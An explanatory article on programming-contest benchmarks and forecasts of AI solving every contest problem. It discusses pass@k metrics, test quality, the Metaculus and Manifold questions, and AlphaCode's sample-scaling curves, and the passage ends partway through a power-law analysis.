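# Can AI solve every problem in a programming contest? Solve-rate forecasts and how they fared

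## Contest formats, solve rates and what solving every problem requires

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve algorithmic puzzles in a fixed time, and a server grades the programs automatically. The oldest of these contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, traces its roots to 1970. According to ICPC, 60,948 students competed in its regional rounds in the season leading up to the 2026 world finals.

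Automatic grading also suits AI research. A language model can attempt the same problems, and its solve rate is the share for which it produces an accepted program within a stated number of attempts. Since 2021 researchers and forecasters have extrapolated solve rates to estimate when AI would solve every problem in a contest. By December 2026 several systems had done so in an elite contest, so anyone can now compare the estimates with what happened. The comparison takes some care because people have meant different things by "solving" programming contests.

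### A contest problem

A manageable example is "Backspace", a problem from the contest site Codeforces that *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces in full. The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. Someone types s from left to right but may press Backspace instead of typing any letter, which deletes the last remaining letter (or does nothing if there is none). The program must print YES if the typist can end up with t, and NO otherwise. From "ababa" the typist can reach "ba", by pressing Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters, but can never reach "bb". The problem statement includes four such examples with their answers. One input may contain up to 100,000 pairs of strings, with at most 200,000 letters in all, and the program is limited to two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

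The obvious program, which tries every combination of letters and Backspaces, is correct. It passes the examples at once because the longest s in them has six letters, which makes 64 combinations. But 30 letters make over a billion combinations, and the constraints allow strings of 100,000 letters, so the program is too slow for long strings.

A fast program reads both strings from the end. If the last letters match, it crosses off both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing the last letter of s, deleting the letter before it, so the program crosses off the last two letters of s and continues. If it matches all of t, the answer is YES. The program looks at each letter at most once, so it uses a small fraction of the two-second limit.

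The judge tells the two programs apart with hidden tests, secret inputs that a program must handle correctly within the time and memory limits. Some of these inputs are so large that the obvious program runs out of time. Early language models often wrote such slow programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on interview-level problems from a public collection called APPS. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the problems, or 7.9% if one also counts programs whose only failures were timeouts.

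A measured solve rate therefore depends on the tests, and a researcher who grades a model without the contest's own judge may not have good ones. Li and colleagues generated many extra tests for their own problem collection, then inspected one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. Only 4% of the programs were wrong, but 46% were either wrong or too slow. Grading on such a collection can therefore overstate a model's solve rate, an error that submitting to the real judge avoids.

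Contamination also inflates solve rates. It occurs when test problems or their solutions were in the model's training data, so the model may be recalling an answer. Chen and colleagues found more than ten public code repositories with solutions to Codeforces problems on a site that supplied Codex's training data. One remedy is to split training and test data by date. Li and colleagues trained only on material public by mid-July 2021 and tested on problems published after 21 September that year. A prospective evaluation, such as a live contest with new problems, is a stronger remedy. It tests the system on problems that were not yet public when the developers finalized it.

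### Four contest formats

At the ICPC World Finals, each team of three shares one computer for five hours. The 2025 finals had twelve problems. The judges reject any program that fails a single hidden test, and a rejected program earns no credit. Teams are ranked by the number of problems they solve, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. For each solved problem, that total includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected submission. The top four teams win gold. ICPC rules require the judges to solve every problem before the contest, so every problem has a solution, but there is no guarantee that one team can find them all in five hours.

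The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an individual contest for school students that gives partial credit. The 2026 rules set three tasks on each of two days, with five hours a day and 100 points per task, for a maximum of 600. Each task has subtasks, often with smaller inputs, so a correct but slow program can still earn some of the points. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per task and keep their best score on each subtask. In the rules' example, one submission earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, another earns 0 and 40, and the contestant receives 70, though each submission alone is worth 40.

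Codeforces holds weekly contests that draw tens of thousands of people. Harder problems are worth more points, and wrong submissions are penalized. Each problem has a difficulty rating, which contestants do not see during the round. "Backspace", for example, is rated 1500, which counts as medium. Contestants also have ratings, based on their results against one another. Forecasts about Codeforces tend to be about contestants' ratings or ranks, neither of which translates directly into a share of problems solved.

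AtCoder, a Japanese site, holds yearly World Tour Finals in two divisions. For 2026, it planned to invite twelve finalists to each. The algorithm division resembles the ICPC, except that contestants compete individually and face far fewer problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five tasks, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, with a five-minute penalty for each wrong attempt. The mirror contest, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)*, lasted 420 minutes. A contestant who solves only the three lowest-scoring tasks solves 60% of the problems but earns about 40% of the points.

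The heuristic division has one open-ended optimisation task, and contestants compete on the quality of their answers. AtCoder's *第三回マスターズ選手権*, the page for a team championship, describes the aim of the format as improving on a solution when the best one is hard to find. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the ranking during the contest is provisional, and AtCoder afterwards runs each contestant's last valid submission on fresh inputs. A contestant can win but cannot fully solve the task, because no attainable score counts as a complete solution.

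### Counting attempts: pass@k and n@k

A person writes a few programs per problem, while a model can write thousands. Each candidate program is called a sample, and a solve rate means little without the number of samples used to reach it.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over the problems. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex sample was correct with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average, pass@1, is about 36%. If samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With ten samples, the chances of solving the three problems are nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, an average of 63%. With a hundred, the chance for the hardest problem rises to 39% and the average to 80%.

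The true success rate p is unknown in practice, so Chen and colleagues generated a larger batch of m samples, counted the c correct ones, and estimated pass@k for each problem as 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If one of five samples is correct, four of the ten possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.40. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 0.36, and Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

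Pass@k is a generous measure because it counts a problem as solved if any of k samples passes the hidden tests, even if the system could not have identified that sample itself. Li and colleagues therefore used n@k, the share of problems solved when the system generates k samples and submits at most n of them, usually with n set to 10. The system must choose its submissions using only information available to a contestant, such as the example tests in the problem statement. Pass@k is the same as k@k, so it is an upper bound on what any selection method can achieve.

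The gap between the two can be large. Suppose a model writes 2,000 programs for a problem and four are correct. The problem counts as solved under pass@2000 for this batch, but ten submissions drawn at random would include a correct program only about 2% of the time. If the system first runs the example tests and 20 programs survive, including the four correct ones, ten random picks from those 20 would include a correct program about 96% of the time. The model is the same in both cases. The improvement comes from the harness, the software around the model that runs code, picks candidates and submits them.

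### From average contestant to full solve

"Human level" in a forecast can mean any of several very different standards. The lowest in common use is the average contestant's score. For 2025, the task averages in IOI's *Tasks* add up to about 252 points out of 600. Even this standard is selective, because people who enter contests are not typical programmers.

A gold medal requires much more. The IOI reported a 2025 cut-off of 438.30 points. But roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, so the cut-off depends on how the others perform, and in 2026 it was only 361.12. Teams can also win gold without solving every problem. At a regional ICPC contest on 29 November 2026, a team solved 10 of the 12 problems, finished fourth and took gold, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest*.

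First place is a higher bar than a gold medal, but it still depends on how other contestants score. The best human score at IOI 2026 was 498.27. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that their AI system scored 535.4 on the same tasks in an unofficial run. That is above the gold cut-off and every human score, but 64.6 points short of a full solve, which means one system solving every problem in one contest within the contest's limits.

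Solving every problem requires full marks on each one, regardless of how other contestants do, and sometimes no contestant gets full marks on a particular problem. Contestants at IOI 2025 averaged 38 points on the task "Migrations", which looks like middling difficulty for that year, but according to the IOI statistics, nobody got full marks on it. An AI system could have outscored every contestant without fully solving that task.

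The most natural reading of "AI can solve every contest problem" is that AI can solve every problem at every contest, which is a stronger claim than any of those above. It is a claim about reliability, so a single perfect score is weak evidence for it.

### The arithmetic of a full solve

If a contest has twelve problems and success on each is independent of success on the others, the probability of solving all twelve is the product of the individual probabilities. A system with a 95% chance on each problem would solve 11.4 on average, but would solve all twelve only 54% of the time.

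| Chance on each problem | Average chance per problem | Chance of a full solve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on all twelve | 95% | 54% |
| 99.1% on all twelve | 99.1% | 90% |
| 93.25% on all twelve | 93.25% | 43% |
| 99% on eleven, 30% on one | 93.25% | 27% |

The last two rows have the same average solve rate, but the system with one hard problem is much less likely to solve the full set. Solving the eleven easy problems every time would raise its chance of a full solve only from 27% to 30%, while raising its solve rate on the hard problem from 30% to 60% would double that chance to 54%. Most benchmarks report an average, but the solve rate on the hardest problem matters more for a full solve.

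Treating the problems as independent is a simplification. A fault in the harness might cause failures on several problems at once, and a strong model might do well on all the hard ones together. However the results depend on each other, the chance of solving everything can never exceed the chance of solving the hardest problem. For the system in the bottom row, the true chance of solving everything must lie between 19% and 30%. For the system at 95% on every problem, it could be anywhere from 40% to 95%.

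A system with a 90% chance of solving every problem at each contest has about a 35% chance of doing so at ten contests in a row. To have a 90% chance of ten in a row, it would need a roughly 99.9% chance of solving each problem.

### What forecasters extrapolate

The simplest way to extrapolate is to plot the best score from each year and extend the trend until it reaches a chosen threshold. The resulting date depends on the threshold and on whether later systems were allowed the same number of attempts as earlier ones.

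Others extrapolate by number of samples. On a set of simpler programming exercises, Chen and colleagues measured pass rates for Codex of 28.8%, 46.8% and 72.3% with 1, 10 and 100 samples. A log-linear trend, which adds a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in samples, cannot continue indefinitely. At the pace of the last step, the rate would reach about 98% with 1,000 samples and pass 100% with 10,000. The curve therefore has to flatten, and where it does so depends on the hardest problems. If the model has a 0.005 chance of solving a problem with each sample, it needs about 460 samples for a 90% chance of solving it at least once. If it has no chance at all, more samples don't help, and a small trial cannot distinguish the two cases.

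A third approach is to extrapolate from training compute, the computation used to train the model, which grows with the model's size. Single-sample pass rates in the Codex family rose from 2.0% at 12 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 28.8% at 12 billion, and Chen and colleagues found that performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve against the logarithm of size. Such a curve may predict the average solve rate well but full solves poorly, because a small step on the curve, from 95% to 99.1% on each of twelve problems, raises the chance of solving all twelve from 54% to 90%.

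Finally, one can extrapolate a rating or a rank. This usefully compares the system with human contestants, but the comparison stops at the best human. A forecast that a system will reach first place may be sound and still leave open whether it will solve a problem like "Migrations", on which no contestant got full marks.

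## The 2021 forecast that a model would solve 80% of APPS competition problems

On 18 June 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when an AI would solve, on the first try, over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, the public collection on which OpenAI tested Codex. None of the models in the original APPS experiments had solved any of these problems. In October 2025, when models were already performing at gold-medal level in contests, the median forecast was May 2027, three months later than in February.

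### APPS and its first scores

In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) gathered 10,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and other sites, along with 131,777 tests and 232,421 human-written solutions. They split the problems evenly between training and testing, and required models to answer in Python.

Each site has its own difficulty scale, so APPS groups the problems into three levels. Introductory problems need no complicated algorithm, such as counting the vowels in a string. Interview problems resemble the questions in technical job interviews. Competition problems are meant to match the most advanced school and university contests, including the IOI. The test half has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems, so a model must solve at least 801 competition problems to exceed 80%.

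Hendrycks and colleagues reported two scores. The "test case average" is the share of tests a program passes, averaged over problems. "Strict accuracy" is the solve rate, the share of problems on which the program passes every test. The two can differ a lot, because a program that always prints NO can pass some tests without solving the problem. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters that the team had trained further on APPS, passed 6.5% of the tests on competition problems but solved none of the problems, even with five attempts at each.

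GPT-2 and GPT-3 also scored zero on the competition level. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but no extra training on APPS, and it solved only three of the 5,000 test problems across all levels. Some of its failures had little to do with algorithms, since about 59% of its programs for introductory problems contained syntax errors, compared with about 3% for GPT-Neo.

Codex did slightly better. In July 2021, a few weeks after the Metaculus question opened, Chen and colleagues reported these competition-level scores:

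| Samples generated per problem | How they counted a success | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sample is correct | 0.02% |
| 100 | At least one is correct | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | At least one is correct | 3.23% |
| 1,000 | One pick from those that pass the example tests is correct | 3.04% |

The first and last rows both involve a single submission, but their scores differ by a factor of about 150. A forecaster has to decide whether "on its first try" allows a system to write a thousand programs in private before submitting one.

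Codex was far from 80% on either reading. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples raised its solve rate by about 2.2 percentage points. At that pace it would have needed another 35 tenfold increases to reach 80%, so anyone who expected a model to get there within a few years had to expect better models.

### The forecast in 2025

The question's author set the bar at more than 80% strict accuracy on the competition level of APPS. If nobody reaches it, the question, Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), stays open until June 2081. Each forecaster spreads probability over possible dates, and the site combines these into a community forecast. Over 2025 it moved as follows:

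| Month of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 28 February 2027 | 24 November 2029 |
| July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 5 April 2027 | 12 November 2029 |
| September 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 12 May 2027 | 2 March 2030 |
| October 2025 | 27 September 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 21 February 2030 |

The forecast in the October row is hard to read as a view about what models could do. In September, a version of Gemini had solved 10 of 12 problems under ICPC rules, a gold-medal performance, according to a Google announcement quoted by Simon Willison. Yet the forecast gave roughly even odds that no model would solve more than 80% of a 2021 collection of problems before the end of May 2027. The question was still open that October and seems not to have been resolved since.

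### Why the median moves later

A forecast of when something will happen has to change as time passes without it happening. Suppose a forecaster held exactly the community's view in February 2025, with a 25% chance of resolution by 30 June 2025, 50% by February 2027 and 75% by November 2029. If 30 June passes without a resolution and the forecaster learns nothing else, only the 75% assigned to later dates remains. Half of that is 37.5%, so the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance of resolution (25% plus 37.5%). If the old forecast was spread evenly between its median and its upper quartile, that date is in July 2028, more than sixteen months after the old median.

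The actual median moved only five weeks between February and July. New evidence of progress may have offset some of the expected delay, but the more important reason is probably that most forecasters did not return to update their predictions. The number of participants rose from 139 to 141 between February and October. By October, the community forecast partly reflected outdated predictions: its lower quartile was a date in September, so it still put a quarter of its probability on days that had already passed.

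Even attentive forecasters could have pushed the median later without doubting the models, because the question resolves only if a model is good enough and someone publishes a qualifying score. Suppose models are already good enough, and forecasters think the yearly chance of a published score is equally likely to be 50% or 5%. The median wait is then about three years. After two years without a score, the probability that the 5% figure is right has risen to 78%, and the median remaining wait is almost nine years. The median date has moved from year three to about year eleven without any change in the models.

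Better models might not help resolve the question either. Researchers have less reason to run a benchmark they expect to be easy, so progress can make it less likely that anyone publishes the required score.

### Who still runs APPS

APPS was a standard coding test for a while, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, included it. But researchers soon began to use it in different ways. *Magicoder* (2023) reports scores on a subset of 300 problems, only 60 of them at competition level. The best model in that comparison solved two of the 60 (3.3%). If a model scored 80% on 60 randomly chosen problems, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the result should count.

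The published scores that do exist are far below 80%. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists 23.3% as the best competition-level result in its APPS table. GPT-4 achieved it with CodeChain, a 2023 method in which the model revises its programs over several rounds. Wizwand, a site that collects results from papers, showed a best single-attempt score of 38% in June 2026. A newer entry in Wizwand's *Competitive Programming* gives 72.72% on an APPS validation set, without stating the difficulty level. Such a site can miss results, so it is weak evidence that no higher score exists.

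A UK government test suite still includes the benchmark. Inspect Evals' *APPS* reports a competition score of 16% for GPT-4 on 50 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 26%. On interview problems, the same version of GPT-4 scored about 30% in this suite and 54% in another group's experiment. The suite's maintainers attribute the gap to the other experiment's more elaborate harness. The suite's default limit is 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which would leave a current reasoning model very few tokens for reasoning.

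No score for a leading 2026 model on the APPS competition level seems to have been published. The likelier reason is that a laboratory would learn little from running the test, rather than that models lack the ability or that it costs too much. Contamination would also cast doubt on a high score, because the problems have been public since 2021. Inability is an unlikely explanation because, as of 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) had Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 100% on olympiad problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues had named the IOI as an example of competition level. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. Gemini 4 Argon's runs cost $5.31 per test on average, so at the same price, running all 1,000 APPS competition problems would cost about $5,300.

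### What faulty tests do to an 80% threshold

Even if a laboratory ran the benchmark and reported 80%, the true solve rate could be lower, because many APPS problems have so few tests that a wrong program might pass them all. The average problem in the test half has about 21 tests, but 890 problems have only two and another 765 have only three. Together these make up a third of the test half. The problems with two tests come mainly from Kattis, and Hendrycks and colleagues included them because they were short of competition problems, so problems with two tests are probably overrepresented at the competition level.

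They checked GPT-Neo's apparent solutions to these problems by hand. Of the accepted programs, 8 of 12 were wrong on problems with two tests, and 1 of 6 was wrong on problems with three. They nevertheless put the false-positive rate below 1%, because 8 wrong programs had passed the tests out of nearly 900 problems that the model had not solved.

That calculation is correct for GPT-Neo, but it is not reassuring about a stronger model. Most of GPT-Neo's programs were so bad that almost any test would catch them. A good model's wrong programs tend to fail only on unusual or very large inputs, and two tests may include neither. If 30% of a model's failures passed the tests, a model that actually solved 71% of the problems would score 80%.

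Time limits have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues stopped each program after three seconds. Counting programs whose only failures were timeouts would have raised Codex's score with 1,000 samples from 3.23% to 5.85%. Inspect Evals allows 120 seconds, so many programs that a contest judge would reject as too slow could pass.

Tests can also reject correct programs, which could make the 80% threshold impossible to reach. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that this never happens, because the source sites have many users who would have noticed. But they graded programs with their own software, which merged the judging functions of several sites. Some contest problems accept any of several valid answers, and software that compares the output with one stored answer would wrongly reject the rest. If such faults affected 5% of the competition problems, a model would have to solve over 84% of the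 others to pass 80% overall. If they affected more than 20%, even a perfect model would fall short. Without an audit of the tests, a forecaster cannot tell how much of a model's shortfall from 80% is due to the model and how much to faulty grading.

### Other forecasts tied to benchmarks

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a small market with a similar design, *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%*. Traders bet on the year in which a model would reach that rate on CodeContests, the problem collection that Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode. The 10@k rule allows ten submissions per problem, which is a clearer limit on attempts than "on its first try".

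When it had only nine traders, the market *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%* gave 2025 a 36% chance, the highest of any year, and put 53% on 2025 or earlier. One trader called bets on the earliest option "free money" and suggested that people had forgotten the market. Odds from so few traders are weak evidence of informed opinion. The market also has the same weakness as the APPS question, since someone must still run CodeContests on a strong model and publish the result. Even a published 90% should be discounted somewhat, because CodeContests' tests accept many programs that are too slow.

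A companion question with a deadline had the same problem. Metaculus opened *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark* (2022) in August 2022. It covered the best single-attempt score on introductory problems, with a separate forecast for each year from 2022 to 2025. For one of those years, the median forecast was 11.9% and Metaculus recorded a result of 7.08%. For another, the median was 42.5% and the recorded result was 54.5%. The second result matches the survey's figure for GPT-3.5 with CodeChain, but the survey lists 71.1% for GPT-4 with the same method, so the outcome may have depended on which published score Metaculus accepted. The question was due to resolve in full by 31 December 2025 but was still not fully resolved in June 2026.

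Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), about a collection of mathematics problems, was due to resolve in August 2025 but, like the APPS question, was still unresolved that October. Contest forecasts are easier to settle because contests take place whether or not any researcher is interested. For RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024), the community put the chance at 1%, and the question resolved as "No" on 5 January 2025.

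Unresolved questions also distort the record of how well forecasters have done. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* left out questions about dates because its author worried, reasonably, about selection effects. Metaculus' *When will programs write programs for us?* (2016) resolved in July 2021, more than five years before the median forecast of November 2026. A review of resolved date questions would count it as a case where forecasters predicted too late a date, but would leave out the APPS question.

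## AlphaCode and the curve of solve rate against number of samples

Li and colleagues at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) built CodeContests, the collection behind the Manifold market. They also built a system called AlphaCode and measured how its solve rate rose with the number of samples. The curve was roughly log-linear, and extending it to 100% gives an estimate of how many samples it would take to solve every problem. That number is far beyond any possible computing budget, but the estimate assumes that the model stays the same, and within two years a better model had moved the whole curve.

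### How AlphaCode chose ten programs from a million

Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode first on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and then on 13,328 contest problems from CodeContests, with an average of about 920 human submissions per problem. Many of these submissions were wrong (73% of those in C++), so the training text stated whether each one was correct. The team could then prompt the model for a correct program when giving it a new problem. The largest model had 41 billion parameters.

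For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs. Near-copies would be no use, so the team varied the programs by having the model write half in Python and half in C++, and by including a random difficulty rating and random topic tags in each prompt. The tags affected how often the model succeeded. On one number theory problem, it wrote 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force", out of about 2,000 samples per tag.

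The harness then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99% of the samples. No program passed on roughly one problem in ten. On many other problems thousands passed, but a lot of them behaved identically, so picking ten at random would have wasted submissions on duplicates.

To avoid this, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write extra test inputs. They didn't know the correct outputs for these inputs, but they only needed to group programs that produced the same outputs. They submitted one program from the largest group, then one from the next largest, and so on, up to ten submissions. Starting with the largest groups worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to agree, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many different ways.

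### Contest placings and solve rates

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests of December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. They ran it after the contests ended and estimated its time penalties. On average, 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode, ranging from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. The average could have been from 48.4% to 77.2%, depending on how quickly the system could have produced its samples. When the work made the cover of *Science*, DeepMind (2022) described the result as a rank within the top 54%, or slightly below the middle.

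The ten-submission limit lowered AlphaCode's average ranking only slightly. Without the limit, the ranking improved to the top 48.8%, but the system used 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4.

For solve rates, the team used two sets of CodeContests problems that were newer than the training data: a validation set, on which they also compared designs, and a test set. Before they added extra tests to the collection, 62% of the accepted programs they inspected were wrong, rather than the 4% mentioned earlier. The same check on APPS found 60% wrong. The best system, the largest model with grouping, had these 10@k scores:

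| Samples per problem | Validation set (117 problems) | Points gained | Test set (165 problems) | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | | 16.4% | |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 5.2 | 25.4% | 9.0 |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 5.6 | 29.6% | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | 2.4 | not reported | |

### Extending the line to 100%

On the validation set, three tenfold increases in the number of samples added 13.2 percentage points to the solve rate, an average of 4.4 each. If that trend continued, gaining the remaining 65.8 points would take 15 more tenfold increases, to 10^21 samples per problem. One of the smaller AlphaCode models, with about 1.1 billion parameters, produced 4.74 samples per second on one of Google's AI chips. At that speed, a million chips would need almost seven million years to generate the samples for a single problem.

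The estimate is also very sensitive to the choice of slope. If each tenfold increase in samples adds 2.4 points, as the last one did, the line reaches 100% after 27 more increases, at about 10^33 samples. The average slope on the test set gives about 10^16. Out of 117 problems, 2.4 points is about three problems, so a handful of problems can change the estimate by a factor of a trillion.

In any case, a straight line is the wrong shape. If one sample in a million is correct for a problem, the chance of getting at least one correct program is about 10% with 100,000 samples, 63% with a million and nearly 100% with ten million. Each tenfold increase in samples therefore mostly adds problems from one narrow band of difficulty. For the line to stay straight until it reached 100%, each further band would have to contain about five of the 117 problems, up to those on which one sample in 10^21 is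 correct, and no problem could be harder than that. There is no obvious reason for difficulty to be distributed this way.

The limit on submissions flattens the curve further, because more samples also bring more wrong programs that pass the example tests. Suppose 1% of the programs that pass are fully correct. Drawing more samples doesn't change that share, so ten picked at random from those that pass include a correct one only 9.6% of the time.

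Grouping helps, but it also has a limit. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a vote among samples settles on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, more samples make the error more certain. AlphaCode submits ten answers instead of one, but if ten wrong behaviours are each more common than the correct one, extra samples similarly make it more certain that the correct one is left out.

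AlphaCode's results fit this explanation. With a million samples, the largest model found programs that passed the example tests on 92% of the validation problems, yet the best system solved only 34%. So AlphaCode failed on more than half of the problems despite having a plausible program to submit. Li and colleagues also found that the 10@k curve bent downwards at high sample counts. For all three systems they compared at up to a million samples, the last tenfold increase in samples brought the smallest gain.

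### AlphaCode 2 moved the curve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (6 December 2023) describes a successor that kept AlphaCode's basic procedure of sampling, filtering and grouping programs. The team replaced the old model with several versions of Gemini Pro, a general-purpose language model, which they trained further on contest problems. They also added a scoring model to pick the most promising program from each of the ten largest groups.

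AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent Codeforces contests, using up to a million samples and ten submissions per problem. AlphaCode had solved 25%. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of contestants, compared with 46% for AlphaCode.

A forecaster extrapolating from AlphaCode's 25% solve rate, at its average gain of 4.4 points per tenfold increase in samples, would have expected 43% to require about four more tenfold increases, or ten billion samples per problem. AlphaCode 2 reached 43% with a million. It needed only about 100 samples to match the score AlphaCode achieved with a million, a 10,000-fold gain in sample efficiency.

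The slope hardly changed from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2. AlphaCode 2's solve rate rose from about 25% with 100 samples to 43% with a million, or 4.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in samples. But it needed only a ten-thousandth as many samples as AlphaCode to reach the same solve rate. Extrapolating AlphaCode's curve could not have predicted this, because every point on that curve came from the same model.

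The 10,000-fold figure refers to samples, though, and the computation needed per sample differs between models. If AlphaCode 2 used ten times as much computation to write each program, the gain in computation would be 1,000-fold. Part of the gain came from better training data and the scoring model. Google DeepMind still considered the system too costly to operate at scale.

Results in the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues gave reason to expect a shift of this kind. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained only on contest problems solved 10.5% of the validation problems with 100,000 samples. The same model, when first trained on GitHub code, solved 12.4% with only 1,000 samples, so the GitHub training helped more than a hundredfold increase in samples.

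Extrapolating from one system to the next would have given a more useful forecast. The solve rate rose by 18 points in the 21 months between the two reports. At that pace, the remaining 57 points would take another five and a half years, until about mid-2029. Two systems are very little to base a trend on, and this projection was probably too slow, given that Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini solved 10 of 12 ICPC problems that September.

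### A power law in place of a straight line

A better formula for the solve rate under repeated sampling should at least stay below 100%. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Large Language Monkeys* after drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem from several open models. They measured coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On CodeContests, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models from the Pythia family solved no problems even with 10,000 samples, probably because their training included less code.

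Brown and colleagues' formula amounts to c ≈ exp(−a·k^(−b)), where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and set of problems. The logarithm of coverage follows a power law in k, so each tenfold increase in k multiplies −ln c by the same factor. In this formula, coverage approaches 100% but never reaches it. They found that the formula fitted most of their curves well, with some clear exceptions.

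AlphaCode's scores show how much the choice of formula matters. They are 10@k scores and not coverage, so this is only an illustration. Fit both a straight line and the power law to the validation scores at 1,000 and a million samples. At the two points in between, the curves differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. Beyond the data they separate:

| Target solve rate | Further tenfold increases, straight line | Further tenfold increases, power law |
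|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 19 |
| 99% | 15 | 37 |
| 100% | 15 | never |

These curves fit the data up to a solve rate of 34% about equally well, so the data provide very little evidence about what a full solve would require.

Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of samples for models from the same family. The models had S-shaped curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways from one another, much like the shift from AlphaCode to AlphaCode 2. Li and colleagues had reported that better models have steeper curves. The two findings are compatible, because the lower half of an S-curve gets steeper as it rises, and a better model is further up the curve at any given number of samples.

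Given the same computation, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters almost always had higher coverage on CodeContests than the 8-billion version, even though the smaller model could generate more samples. The smaller model generally did better on three sets of mathematics problems.

### Why the hardest problems dominate

The power law is puzzling at first because no single problem follows one. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that all k fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how these exponential curves can average to a power law. The easy problems are soon solved, leaving a tail of problems with tiny success probabilities.

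Suppose, for example, that the problems' success probabilities per sample, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of problems still unsolved after k samples is the integral of (1 − p)^k over p from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(k + 1). Nine samples leave 10% unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. The average failure rate falls only roughly in proportion to 1/k, even though each problem's own failure rate falls exponentially.

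Real contest sets may have many more problems with success probabilities near zero. The density b·p^(b−1), with b between 0 and 1, is one way to represent this. The share of problems with a success probability below x is then x^b. Setting b = 1 gives the even spread. With b = 0.1, about a quarter of the problems have probabilities below one in a million.

For large k, only small values of p contribute much to the integral, and for those values (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Substituting u = pk gives an unsolved share of about Γ(1 + b)·k^(−b), where Γ(1 + b) is a constant between 0.88 and 1. Cutting the unsolved share to a tenth therefore takes 10^(1/b) times as many samples, which is ten times as many for b = 1, a hundred times for b = 0.5 and ten billion times for b = 0.1.

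The last column of this table applies the formula to a contest with twelve problems drawn at random from each distribution. A problem counts as solved if any sample is correct. As in the earlier arithmetic, a 90% chance of solving all twelve requires an average solve rate of about 99.1%.

| Success probabilities | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 1,000 | Solved with 1,000,000 | Samples per problem for a 90% chance of a full solve |
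|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every problem | 9.1% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50 |
| b = 1 | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | about 110 |
| b = 0.5 | 33% | 97% | 99.9% | about 10,000 |
| b = 0.1 | 9.1% | 52% | 76% | about 2 × 10^20 |

The top and bottom rows have the same solve rate with one sample, but the number of samples needed to solve every problem differs by a factor of more than 10^18. A system that scores 76% with a million samples can still need 10^14 times as many to solve every problem.

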